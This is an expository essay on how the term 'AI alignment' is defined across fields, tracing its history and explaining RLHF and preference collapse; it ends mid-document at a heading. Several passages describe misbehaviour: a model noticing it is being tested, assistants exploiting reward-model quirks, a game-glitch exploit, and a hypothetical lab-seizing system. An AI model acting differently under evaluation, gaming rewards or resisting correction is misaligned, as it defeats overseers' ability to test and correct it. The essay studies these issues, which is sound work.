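# What "aligned" means in machine learning, economics, philosophy and science and technology studies

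## What a definition of alignment has to settle

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act according to what people want or value. Researchers also use "alignment" for the property that this effort aims to give a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a familiar failure, in which developers train a chatbot to say things that users approve of and it learns to pander to their opinions. Most writers would call that chatbot misaligned, but for different reasons, because they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

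The published definitions sound alike. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, quote several from the machine learning literature. In one, aligned systems "adhere to or act in accordance with human values". In another, from Li and colleagues, the standard is the "intended goals, interests, and values, as envisioned by their designers". They also quote Varshney (2023), who argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that application developers should be able to tune a model to the "social norms and values of their user community". Varshney presents this as a requirement for one kind of alignment, in which communities could bring their own values to a model, not as a general definition.

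Suppose a betting firm designs a chatbot to keep customers gambling, and the chatbot does this very well. It is aligned by the designers' standard. Most people would probably say it is not aligned with human values, though the phrase "human values" leaves open whose values count. Whether it is aligned by the user community's standard depends on what gamblers and their families think of it, and on whether anyone outside the firm can change it.

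"Aligned", like "compatible", needs a second term. Jha and colleagues call alignment a binary relation and ask of any definition what has to be aligned with what. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks for whom a system is aligned, to what degree and by what standard. Sorting these into four questions helps in comparing fields.

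- What is the agent? The agent is the party whose conduct someone wants to align.
- Who is the principal? The principal is the party on whose behalf the agent acts, or whose wishes or claims set the standard.
- What stands for the principal's values? Instructions, preferences and moral principles are all candidates, and the one that the agent has to match is the alignment target.
- What test shows success? People may look at the agent's behaviour, its internal workings, its effects on the world, or the procedure that produced the target.

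Later sections put the same four questions to machine learning, AI safety research, economics, philosophy, and science and technology studies (STS).

### Basic concepts

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This lets it write, answer questions and operate other software when connected to it. Varshney divides its development into two stages. In pre-training, the program processes trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), which may take months on thousands of processors and produces a base model that is fluent but hard to direct. Developers then change the model's behaviour with worked examples, judgements about which of its outputs are better, or written rules. People apply the word "alignment" to any of these later steps, whether the aim is to make the model follow instructions, hold a conversation or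 respect a moral norm. Varshney therefore calls the term an "empty signifier", a word with no fixed concept behind it.

Some training methods use a reward function, a rule that gives a numerical score to what a system does, and adjust the system to score higher. The rule for chess is easy to write, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for a good answer to a medical question, so developers use something they can measure, such as people's ratings of answers. "Objective function" is the broader term for a mathematical statement of what a system is to optimise.

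A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring tea to coffee. A utility function gives each option a number, so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If someone ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 5 and 0, since only the order matters. For choices between gambles, economists use a stricter kind of utility, in which the gaps between the numbers matter too. Not every set of preferences has a utility function. If the same person also preferred water to tea, the function would need u(tea) > u(coffee) > u(water) > u(tea), which is impossible. The person must also be able to compare every pair of options, though they may be indifferent between them.

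Reward functions and utility functions are easy to confuse because both produce numbers. A reward function is a tool that developers make, while a utility function describes what somebody prefers, whether or not anyone has written it down. A developer who trains a system on a reward function, hoping to serve a user, assumes that it ranks outcomes in nearly the same way as the user's utility function.

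Delegation means giving someone else a task and some power to decide how to do it. LaCroix's examples are employers and employees, shareholders and managers, and citizens and their elected representatives. In each pair, the second party (the agent) may act in ways that do not serve the first (the principal).

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. For software that forecasts crime, the system includes the police force whose past arrests supply the data, the officers who act on the forecasts, and the residents of the districts they patrol. LaCroix points out that these residents are the least able to get the software corrected.

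### The four questions applied to one system

Varshney gives an example simple enough to analyse. Jacaranda Health, an organisation working in East Africa, took Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for download, and trained it further on 322 million tokens of Kiswahili. It then trained the model to answer questions about healthcare, agriculture and other local matters. The resulting model, UlizaLlama, is a step towards a digital platform for maternal health called PROMPTS.

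The agent could be Llama 2, UlizaLlama or the whole platform. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. If a model produces dangerous advice and a filter catches it every time, the system behaves well even though the model does not. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "AI agent" for an AI that makes plans and acts on its surroundings over many steps with little or no human oversight. Usage elsewhere is looser. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) reports that the word has no single clear use, and defines an agent as an artificial entity that changes its environment in accordance with an objective function. Jha and colleagues think that many disputes over alignment are really about what the agent is, with each side judging a different object.

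There are just as many candidates for principal: Meta, Jacaranda Health, the women who send in questions, and their families. LaCroix divides such parties into shareholders (users, designers, companies), on whose behalf the system acts, and stakeholders, whom it affects. *AI Agents and the Law* defines value alignment as acting in accordance with users' values, although it allows that the developer may supply the objective function. Stanford HAI's *What is AI Alignment?* describes alignment as having goals and behaviour that match "what people actually want", but doesn't specify which people. Varshney challenges companies that train models to be helpful and harmless by asking, "Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?" Jacaranda Health could decide for itself whom the model should serve because it could download and retrain it, whereas an organisation that rents access to a closed model largely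 has to accept the provider's choice.

UlizaLlama's values come from the texts and example answers its makers chose, because no one can load values into a program directly. Such choices are hard even on a small scale. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes an early attempt to remove bias from the word associations a program had learned. The researchers deleted the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so someone had to decide that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning. Großmann distinguishes three difficulties: deciding what the target ought to be, finding out what people want, and keeping up as their wants change. The system itself may cause that change. If women get used to asking a phone for medical advice, their idea of good care may shift, and answers that once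 disappointed them may come to satisfy them even though the model hasn't improved.

A definition also has to settle how alignment is tested. Jacaranda Health could ask nurses to rate the answers, or it could compare the health of mothers who use the platform with that of mothers who do not. These tests can give different results, since sound advice sometimes ends badly. Großmann objects to any test that works backwards from harm. If an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, its conduct would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test by outcomes would reclassify the same conduct as misaligned decades afterwards. Großmann would rather fix the target in advance, much as negligence law judges an act by what a person could have known when acting. This is a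 good argument against loose talk of "unintended" results, because almost any harm can be called unintended once it has happened. It is weaker against someone who states beforehand which harms count and over what period.

Tests of behaviour can be unreliable because a system may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that output from Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 often included remarks about being in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. OpenAI's wording, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, requires aligned systems to be "responsive to human oversight" as well as to behave as intended. Responsiveness needs a separate test because a system can do its task well and still resist correction.

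Set side by side, the short definitions are fullest on what stands for values and thinnest on the test.

| Definition | Agent | Principal | What stands for values | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human values" wording in Jha and colleagues | AI systems | Humans in general | "Values", with no further detail | None |
| Li and colleagues' wording in Jha and colleagues | AI systems | Designers | Intended goals, interests and values | None |
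| Varshney | A language model | The user community | Social norms and values, plus local regulation | Whether developers are free to tune the model |
| *AI Agents and the Law* | An AI system | Users | Users' values | None |
| Stanford HAI | An AI system's goals and behaviour | "People" | Values, rules and intentions | Doing the right thing in new situations too |
| OpenAI's wording in thezvi | AI systems | Whoever does the intending and overseeing | Intended behaviour | Behaving as intended and responding to oversight |

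### Hidden assumptions

A definition can also depend on an assumption it does not state, which is harder to spot than an empty cell in the table. Bengio and colleagues quote a common definition on which alignment makes an AI's "goals, values, and behaviours" consistent with those that its creators or operators intend. This definition assumes that the system has goals coherent enough to compare with the intended ones. Bengio and colleagues say that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's most advanced systems have. In practice, research therefore deals only with behaviour, under the shorter definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

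LaCroix makes a stronger claim, that an artificial agent has no inherent values, only an objective function that people program. If so, the "values" in the common definition are just another name for that function. Researchers who worry about AI systems seizing control would disagree. As Jha and colleagues describe their view, a system may end up pursuing a different objective from the one its developers specified. The common definition cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes that systems have goals.

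A hidden assumption in a definition may be true. Someone who builds a chess program, for example, can assume that all players agree on what winning is. Problems arise when people apply a definition in a setting where its assumption is false. One way to find such an assumption is to suppose it is false and check whether we can still use the definition to decide what is aligned.

### The five fields

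Machine learning researchers build programs that improve at a task by finding patterns in data. They mostly approach alignment through training and judge the result by the model's outputs. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of them came to alignment through concern about future systems more capable than people, and they ask what such a system would be trying to do.

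Economics studies how people and organisations choose when resources are scarce, and how prices, contracts and incentives steer their choices. Economists recognise alignment as an old problem of delegation, in which one party acts for another but has different aims or better information. Philosophy here means chiefly moral and political philosophy, which studies what people ought to do and what they can justify to one another. Philosophers ask which wishes should count, and what could make a standard legitimate among people who disagree. STS examines how social arrangements shape knowledge and technology, and how technology reshapes those arrangements. Its scholars tend to look for alignment, or the lack of it, in the whole sociotechnical system.

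Researchers work across these fields. LaCroix presented a model from economics at a computing conference and argued that alignment is a problem of governance. Varshney, an electrical engineer and computer scientist and a self-described layperson in moral philosophy, bases a proposal for language models on Hindu ethics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, wrote *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* together.

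Definitions also differ within a field. Jha and colleagues find three separate ideals of alignment in the machine learning literature alone, and two surveys that appeared a month apart in 2023 define the term differently. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) reports no consensus on a definition and offers its own, which requires both the "outer" objective that developers specify and the "inner" one that the system comes to pursue to align with human values. *AI Alignment* (2023) defines the aim as making systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", though it too gives more attention to objectives than to capabilities. A model that behaved well in every situation it met, while pursuing an objective that didn't align with human values, would meet the second definition but not the first.

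## How the word entered AI research and changed meaning

AI researchers settled on the name "alignment" for their problem in 2014, though a few people had been writing about it for much longer. Since then, authors have kept the word but changed the kind of machine they meant, the people it should serve, or the standard it had to meet. Many of today's disagreements over definitions stem from these changes.

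### Wiener and "Friendly AI"

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from the records of past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a program develops strategies that its maker did not foresee, and it may act faster than anyone can follow. Wiener warned that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they need to know beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

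Wiener gave two examples that later writers could have used unchanged. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt because it keeps making bottles for six months after it should have stopped. A government trains a machine for nuclear war by having it play war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. The principal is a businessman in one case and a nation in the other, but Wiener wrote "we" as if this made no difference. He did recognize that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and thought that nobody could have both completely. He expected the same to be true of machines as they improved, so better instructions would not be enough.

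Forty years later Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean that AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world produce "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions". Humanity was now the principal, and a system counted as friendly if it behaved in ways a person would roughly call friendly, whatever its internal design.

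Yudkowsky's standard for the system was more demanding than the one in Wiener's article. He imagined a world where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, each believing that its own side causes fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side was safer, whatever its programmers believed. A "truly perfect" one would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. While Wiener had worried about machines that departed from their makers' wishes, Yudkowsky wanted a machine that could depart from its makers' opinions when those were mistaken. He also wanted it to respect their deeper intentions, including any intention that it should outgrow them.

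Yudkowsky then proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes it as carrying out humanity's well-informed will where people broadly agree, and notes that Yudkowsky left open how much agreement is enough. MIRI later stopped treating the proposal as a realistic first goal, and MIRI's use of "aligned" changed at about the same time.

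### Two meanings in 2014

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in a short comment on AI risk published in November 2014 that a system's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". He called this the value alignment problem. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) quote his warning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

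He also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*, it will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values, because doing so can slightly improve its score on the objective. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. In Wiener's factory, for example, the objective includes the number of bottles made but not the number unsold, so unsold bottles pile up without limit.

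Russell proposed a possible remedy in a 2015 answer for Edge, a website that collects essays by scientists. AI researchers had taken the utility function as given and worked on maximising it. Russell wanted the machine to learn what people value. One method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It learns how to act so that its owner gets what the owner values, rather than acquiring a taste for coffee itself.

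"Values" in this sense include a liking for coffee as well as moral convictions. When a writer for Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* objected that human cultures are too varied for one set of values, Russell replied that he knew of nobody in alignment research who thought there was a single universal set to put into the machine. He accepted that people are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions are imperfect evidence of what they want. He still set a high standard for success, calling for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and applied it to ordinary machines, including self-driving cars, as well as to hypothetical superintelligent ones.

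MIRI published its first agenda under the new name a month after Russell's comment, and announced it on 23 December in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). In the agenda itself, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, call a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They split the work into three challenges:

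- building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it is given;
- specifying beneficial goals in formal terms;
- making sure that the agent helps its programmers to correct it, since the first version will contain mistakes.

Russell had mostly discussed what lies behind the second item. Soares and Fallenstein focused mostly on the first, because it offered the most questions they could work on at the time. They worried about it because of an experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a search program build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out those computers would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good test results are not enough for a system much cleverer than its makers. They wanted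 a theoretical explanation of why it would keep behaving well.

The agenda's definition of the agent was therefore narrower than Russell's and excluded every system that existed in 2014. The principal was humanity, though *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, another version of the document, concedes in a footnote that the interests of sentient beings would be more careful wording. The agenda did not define "beneficial" and left that to future research on how a machine could learn what to value.

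### Who chose the word

Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, recalls that Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "Friendly AI" in 2014. Both disliked "the control problem", the phrase used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Bensinger, Russell suggested "alignment" in conversation before anyone had publicly used it to name the problem. MIRI liked the word but shortened "value alignment" to "alignment", because it did not want people to think that teaching values to a machine was the whole problem.

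In *AI Alignment*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky also credits Russell, but only with the longer phrase "value alignment problem". This entry is separate from the 2023 survey of the same title.

Russell has reportedly denied coining the name. A forum user who had helped to host an event with him asked him about it there and later wrote about his answer, but did not give his exact words, so it is unclear which name he meant. He could have suggested the term to MIRI without inventing it, and Shapiro and Shachter had already written about "value alignment" in 2002.

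The surviving documents narrow the dates but don't settle the matter. According to Bensinger, MIRI's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's comment appeared in the same month as the later draft. Earlier drafts already contained the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", and earlier MIRI papers occasionally referred to AI aligned with human values, among other wordings. This evidence is consistent with Bensinger's story, but also with two groups picking up an ordinary English word at about the same time and later remembering the conversation in which they agreed on it. Bensinger and Yudkowsky worked at the same institute, so their accounts are not independent.

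Researchers did not adopt the term at once. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reproduces a passage from it that uses the phrase "robust and beneficial". Three months after the letter, the magazine summarized Russell's aim in its own words as keeping machines "aligned with human values".

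### From humanity to the operators

In July 2016 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda, which the institute expected to take up about half its time from then on. The question was now how to design learning systems whose behaviour is "aligned with the interests of the operators". An operator is whoever runs the system, which could be a hospital or an army, so taken literally, this definition allows an aligned system to be bad for nearly everyone.

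Taylor and colleagues did not take it quite so literally. In the same paper they speak of matching the designers' intentions, and say capable systems should follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". Their main example is a team that asks an advanced system to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to build huge numbers of robotic laboratories that work quickly and badly damage the biosphere. Here the operators want what almost anyone would want, so the example cannot show whose interests come first when they conflict. If the team did not mind the damage, a system could be aligned with its operators but not with humanity.

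The kind of agent under study also changed, from smarter-than-human systems in general in the 2014 agenda to systems built with methods similar to existing machine learning in the new one. The solutions still had to keep working as those systems became far more capable. Taylor and colleagues say that a system "has goals" if it is optimising some objective function, and they make no claim about anything like desire. This definition avoids the difficulty, raised by Bengio and colleagues, of finding out whether a modern AI system has coherent goals of its own. Misalignment is also easy to illustrate with simple programs under this definition. A program rewarded for its score in a video game may discover a glitch that gives very high scores and then ignore the parts of the game its programmers cared about, and a better learner is more likely to find the glitch.

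Bensinger says the meaning changed because deep learning had altered MIRI's expectations. AI capabilities were advancing too fast for anyone to work out the details of coherent extrapolated volition first, and the new systems looked much harder to analyse and direct than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. In practice, Bensinger says, MIRI came to use "aligned" for something more like "aimable". It illustrated the problem with a deliberately unphilosophical task in which an AI must produce two strawberries identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or disruptive along the way. Judging whether the strawberries match requires no theory of the good life, but it is difficult to get a very powerful system to do a limited job and nothing else.

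### The split as Bensinger remembers it

According to Bensinger, Russell and MIRI had by this time discovered that they meant different things. Russell had understood the project as giving an AI good goals, including a disposition to defer to people. MIRI had meant getting good outcomes from powerful AI by whatever technical means would work, including limiting a system's abilities and "boxing" it, or isolating it from the outside world.

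Suppose engineers build a system that wants to seize control of its laboratory, but they make it too poor at deception to succeed, and it keeps designing useful medicines. The system is misaligned in Russell's sense, because its goals are bad, but the engineers may have solved at least part of the alignment problem in MIRI's sense, because they are getting the medicines safely. Bensinger later called the two ideas intent alignment and outcome alignment. He thinks the first became common because Russell and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, promoted it, and that the word "alignment" did not make that reading inevitable.

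Bensinger warned readers to treat his history with some skepticism. He had written it after a brief talk with Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, first author of the 2014 agenda, said after a quick reading that it did not quite match his own recollections.

The early documents give some reasons for the same caution. Bensinger presents the broad meaning as MIRI's view from the start, with "friendliness" already meaning good behaviour, however people achieved it, in 2001. Yudkowsky did define the term by behaviour, but he ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since such a solution would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain an AI by force. Boxing and limits on capability are close to what he excluded. The December 2014 definition is not a clear case of outcome alignment either, because a system that "reliably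 pursues beneficial goals" has good goals. Christiano has made this point. He also remembers Bensinger recommending the word to him for the problem of getting an AI to act on its developers' behalf, which is much narrower than getting good outcomes for the world.

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry is better evidence for the broad meaning. It defines alignment as the whole research topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". It compares alignment to pointing a rocket in the right direction, and describes value alignment, in Russell's sense, as the main subproblem. The entry is dated March 2015, but Yudkowsky updated it in January 2017, so the wording may date from either year. Between 2014 and 2017, people at MIRI wrote down at least three standards (beneficial goals, the operators' interests and good outcomes), and their later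 recollections make the period sound more orderly than it was.

### The name of a field

In 2018 the word became a label for a community. Rohin Shah started a newsletter on AI alignment in April, and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, opened in July. Christiano had renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" sometime between 2016 and 2018. Russell moved toward "control", and the subtitle of his 2019 book includes "the Problem of Control".

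None of this changed the agent, the principal or the target. But it made a definition less necessary, because a researcher could now work "on alignment" by joining a recognisable group that read the same newsletter. Someone trying to make a language model follow instructions and someone studying the mathematics of idealised agents could both say they worked on alignment without agreeing on what an aligned system would be.

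Counting the word "alignment" does not show how quickly the new sense spread. *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gave the number of academic search results for the word in successive five-year periods. They rose from 19,000 in 1970–1974 to 1.22 million in 2010–2014, then fell to 967,000 in 2020–2024, even as AI researchers took up the word. The counts include every sense of it, and older uses, from the alignment of wheels to the matching of genetic sequences, far outnumber the new one. The numbers also look doubtful, because for 2005–2014 the search returned more hits for "alignment" than for "results", which is hard to believe of academic writing.

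The same post suggests that the game *Dungeons & Dragons* may have helped bring the word into wider use. In the game, a character's alignment is its own moral outlook, such as lawful good or chaotic evil, and the character does not have to be aligned with anybody. There is no sign that Russell or MIRI took the word from the game, but its usage shows how naturally listeners can take "an aligned AI" to mean a good AI, when the speaker may have meant only one that does what its operator wants.

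### A property of a product

Until the early 2020s, most writing on alignment concerned future systems or small experiments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the word to a product that customers were already paying for, OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 often made things up, produced offensive text or ignored what people had asked for. Ouyang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that such models "are not aligned with their users", and used people's judgements of GPT-3's answers to train a new version, InstructGPT.

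The agent was now a language model. It was misaligned because its makers had trained it for one task, predicting text, and were selling it for another, whereas the misaligned agent in the MIRI papers wanted to seize resources. The principal had changed again, from the operators to the users, who in OpenAI's case were its customers. The target was the user's intention, which Ouyang and colleagues defined broadly to include explicit instructions as well as "implicit intentions" such as staying truthful and avoiding bias and harm. But a user who wants a convincing lie has no implicit intention that the model stay truthful. Calling truthfulness part of the user's intention hides the fact that somebody else decided the model should be truthful.

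Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. They say that the training aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of these contractors and of OpenAI's own researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors also did most of the judging afterwards, on requests from customers whose data had not been used in the training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is good evidence that the training did what the contractors wanted, but weaker evidence that it did what users wanted, because the users supplied the requests and did not judge the answers.

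In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to make its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". "More aligned" would have made little sense under the agenda of 2014, in which a system much cleverer than people either reliably pursued beneficial goals or was a danger to them. Degrees of alignment make sense for a product because each version can do better than the last in a comparison. Ouyang and colleagues also found that the new training made the model worse at some standard language tests. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and could reduce it a good deal by mixing some of the original kind of training back in.

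### Working definitions since 2022

Recent definitions tend to allow several of these meanings. Burden calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. This definition works well for a history of the field because it covers Russell's usage as well as alignment with the operators of 2016 or with OpenAI's customers, but anyone who uses it to assess a system has to name the entity first.

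The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) treated alignment broadly when it announced a special track on the subject for its 2026 conference. The stated aim, in a call for papers reproduced on Language Log, is that the "goals and actions" of AI systems should be aligned with human values, which covers both intentions and behaviour. The listed topics include modelling people's preferences, supervising capable systems, government policy, and ways for affected communities to help choose the values. They also include defending systems against people who try to misuse them, where the user is the adversary and a model aligned only with its users would be a problem.

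Definitions meant for use in research and testing are narrower. Bengio and colleagues report the standard as what a system's creators or operators intend, which is close to MIRI's 2016 wording but replaces interests with intentions. This change makes testing easier because developers can write down their intentions and compare them with what the system does. It also removes a safeguard, because an operator can intend something against their own interests, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did.

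OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, adds that an aligned system should be responsive to human oversight. The 2022 phrase "aligned with their users" did not include this requirement. This requirement returns to the third challenge of Soares and Fallenstein, that a system should help people correct it because its makers will have made mistakes. They were thinking of machines that did not yet exist, whereas OpenAI has to decide who may correct a system already in use, and whether that includes customers.

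## Alignment in machine learning as behaviour that people rate well

Machine learning engineers usually call one version of a language model more aligned than another when people, or programs standing in for people, rate its answers more highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, made it practical to train models to be aligned in this sense. It turns people's comparisons between answers into a reward function, then trains the model to score well on that function. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and video games, and later on models that summarise text.

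The mathematics consists of a few short formulas, none of which defines "aligned", so the definition has to come from the people who write the examples, give the instructions and choose the settings.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a model is given to respond to). They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, so the contractors' idea of a good answer shaped the model before anyone compared answers.

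Contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, so this was a cheap way to collect comparisons. Most of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors had to guess what each customer had wanted. To save money, usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so the data rarely showed whether a second would have agreed.

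The next step is to fit a reward model, a second language model that gives each answer a score. The scores have to predict people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which works much like chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and exp(z) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Engineers adjust the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes none of them. A reward model can therefore rank one answer above another, but no fixed score marks an answer as good enough.

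*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the assumption behind this formula, which is that each answer has a hidden reward and people's choices depend on that reward plus a random term. The random term could represent careless mistakes or real differences in taste, but the reward model keeps only the shared score.

Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that only chased the score would drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise the average of

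r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. A large β keeps the habits that the model picked up earlier, while a small one gives more power to the ratings, so this technical setting also affects whose standard the model ends up following.

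Even with the penalty, an assistant can learn to raise its score without improving its answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained an assistant on the scores from one model and used the other only as a check. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model scored the assistant higher than the second did, so some of the apparent improvement came from exploiting quirks of the first model.

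### A 60/40 disagreement

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a gap between their scores of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use a known solution to the training problem to work out what happens next. If training finds the best possible model, then

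final odds of A = starting odds of A × exp(gap / β)

If the starting model is evenly split and β is 0.1, the final odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives answer A about 98% of the time.

| Starting share of A | Final share with β = 1 | Final share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 7% | 75% |

Only the top left case reproduces the raters' split. It requires an evenly divided starting model, which Xiao and colleagues consider practically impossible for a language model. When they took pairs of answers from two real models, the starting probabilities were very often close to 0% or 100%, perhaps because a longer text is automatically less probable than a shorter one. The table's bottom left case shows that a lopsided starting model can override the preference of a majority of raters as well as that of a minority.

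With no penalty, the model gives A every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this result, known as preference collapse, and covers newer methods that skip the separate reward model. Those methods still contain an implicit reward, calculated from how far the model has moved from its starting point, so they still depend on that starting point. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so the percentages in the table are better read as showing which way training pushes the model than as a forecast.

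Whether 98% is a fault depends on the question. If A gives the correct dose of a medicine and B gives a dangerous one, the 40% made a mistake, and a good model should never answer B. If A and B are recipes for a vegan and a meat dinner, the 40% just have different tastes. Both cases produce the same ratings and therefore the same training, so RLHF treats disagreement as noise, in the sense that it handles every minority preference as if it were a mistake.

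Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the model's probabilities match those implied by the reward model. In their experiments, it reduced the mismatch by 29% for one model and 41% for another. They measured the mismatch against the reward model's preferences, so the result does not show a closer match to people's preferences. In the medical case, a model that matched perfectly would recommend the dangerous dose 40% of the time.

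### InstructGPT's raters and their instructions

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Nineteen of the roughly 40 answered a survey about themselves, of whom 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Over 96% of the training data was in English. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that developers commonly look for well-educated raters with excellent English.

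The contractors had also passed a screening test. It measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a pass mark of roughly 75%. People who often disagreed with the researchers were therefore less likely to be hired. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

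To check whether they had fitted the model only to this group's preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired other contractors who had not taken the screening test. These contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. In another check, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data was used in training with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that the ratings did not reflect the tastes of a few individuals. It is weaker evidence about people outside this pool of contractors, because the new contractors came from the same two suppliers.

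The instructions given to contractors mattered as much as who the contractors were. When producing training data, contractors had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about". The researchers had put off the hard decisions about when a model should refuse a request. OpenAI therefore evaluated InstructGPT by a different definition of a good answer from the one it used in training. In borderline cases, contractors had to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant, a standard that suits customer support better than political argument.

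The researchers first asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because contractors had to speculate about how someone would use the text. Instead, they asked about features visible in the text, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors and they themselves had influenced the model, and that OpenAI's customers had done so indirectly. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees. They also warned that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, much as the betting firm does with its chatbot. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

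### Helpful, honest, harmless

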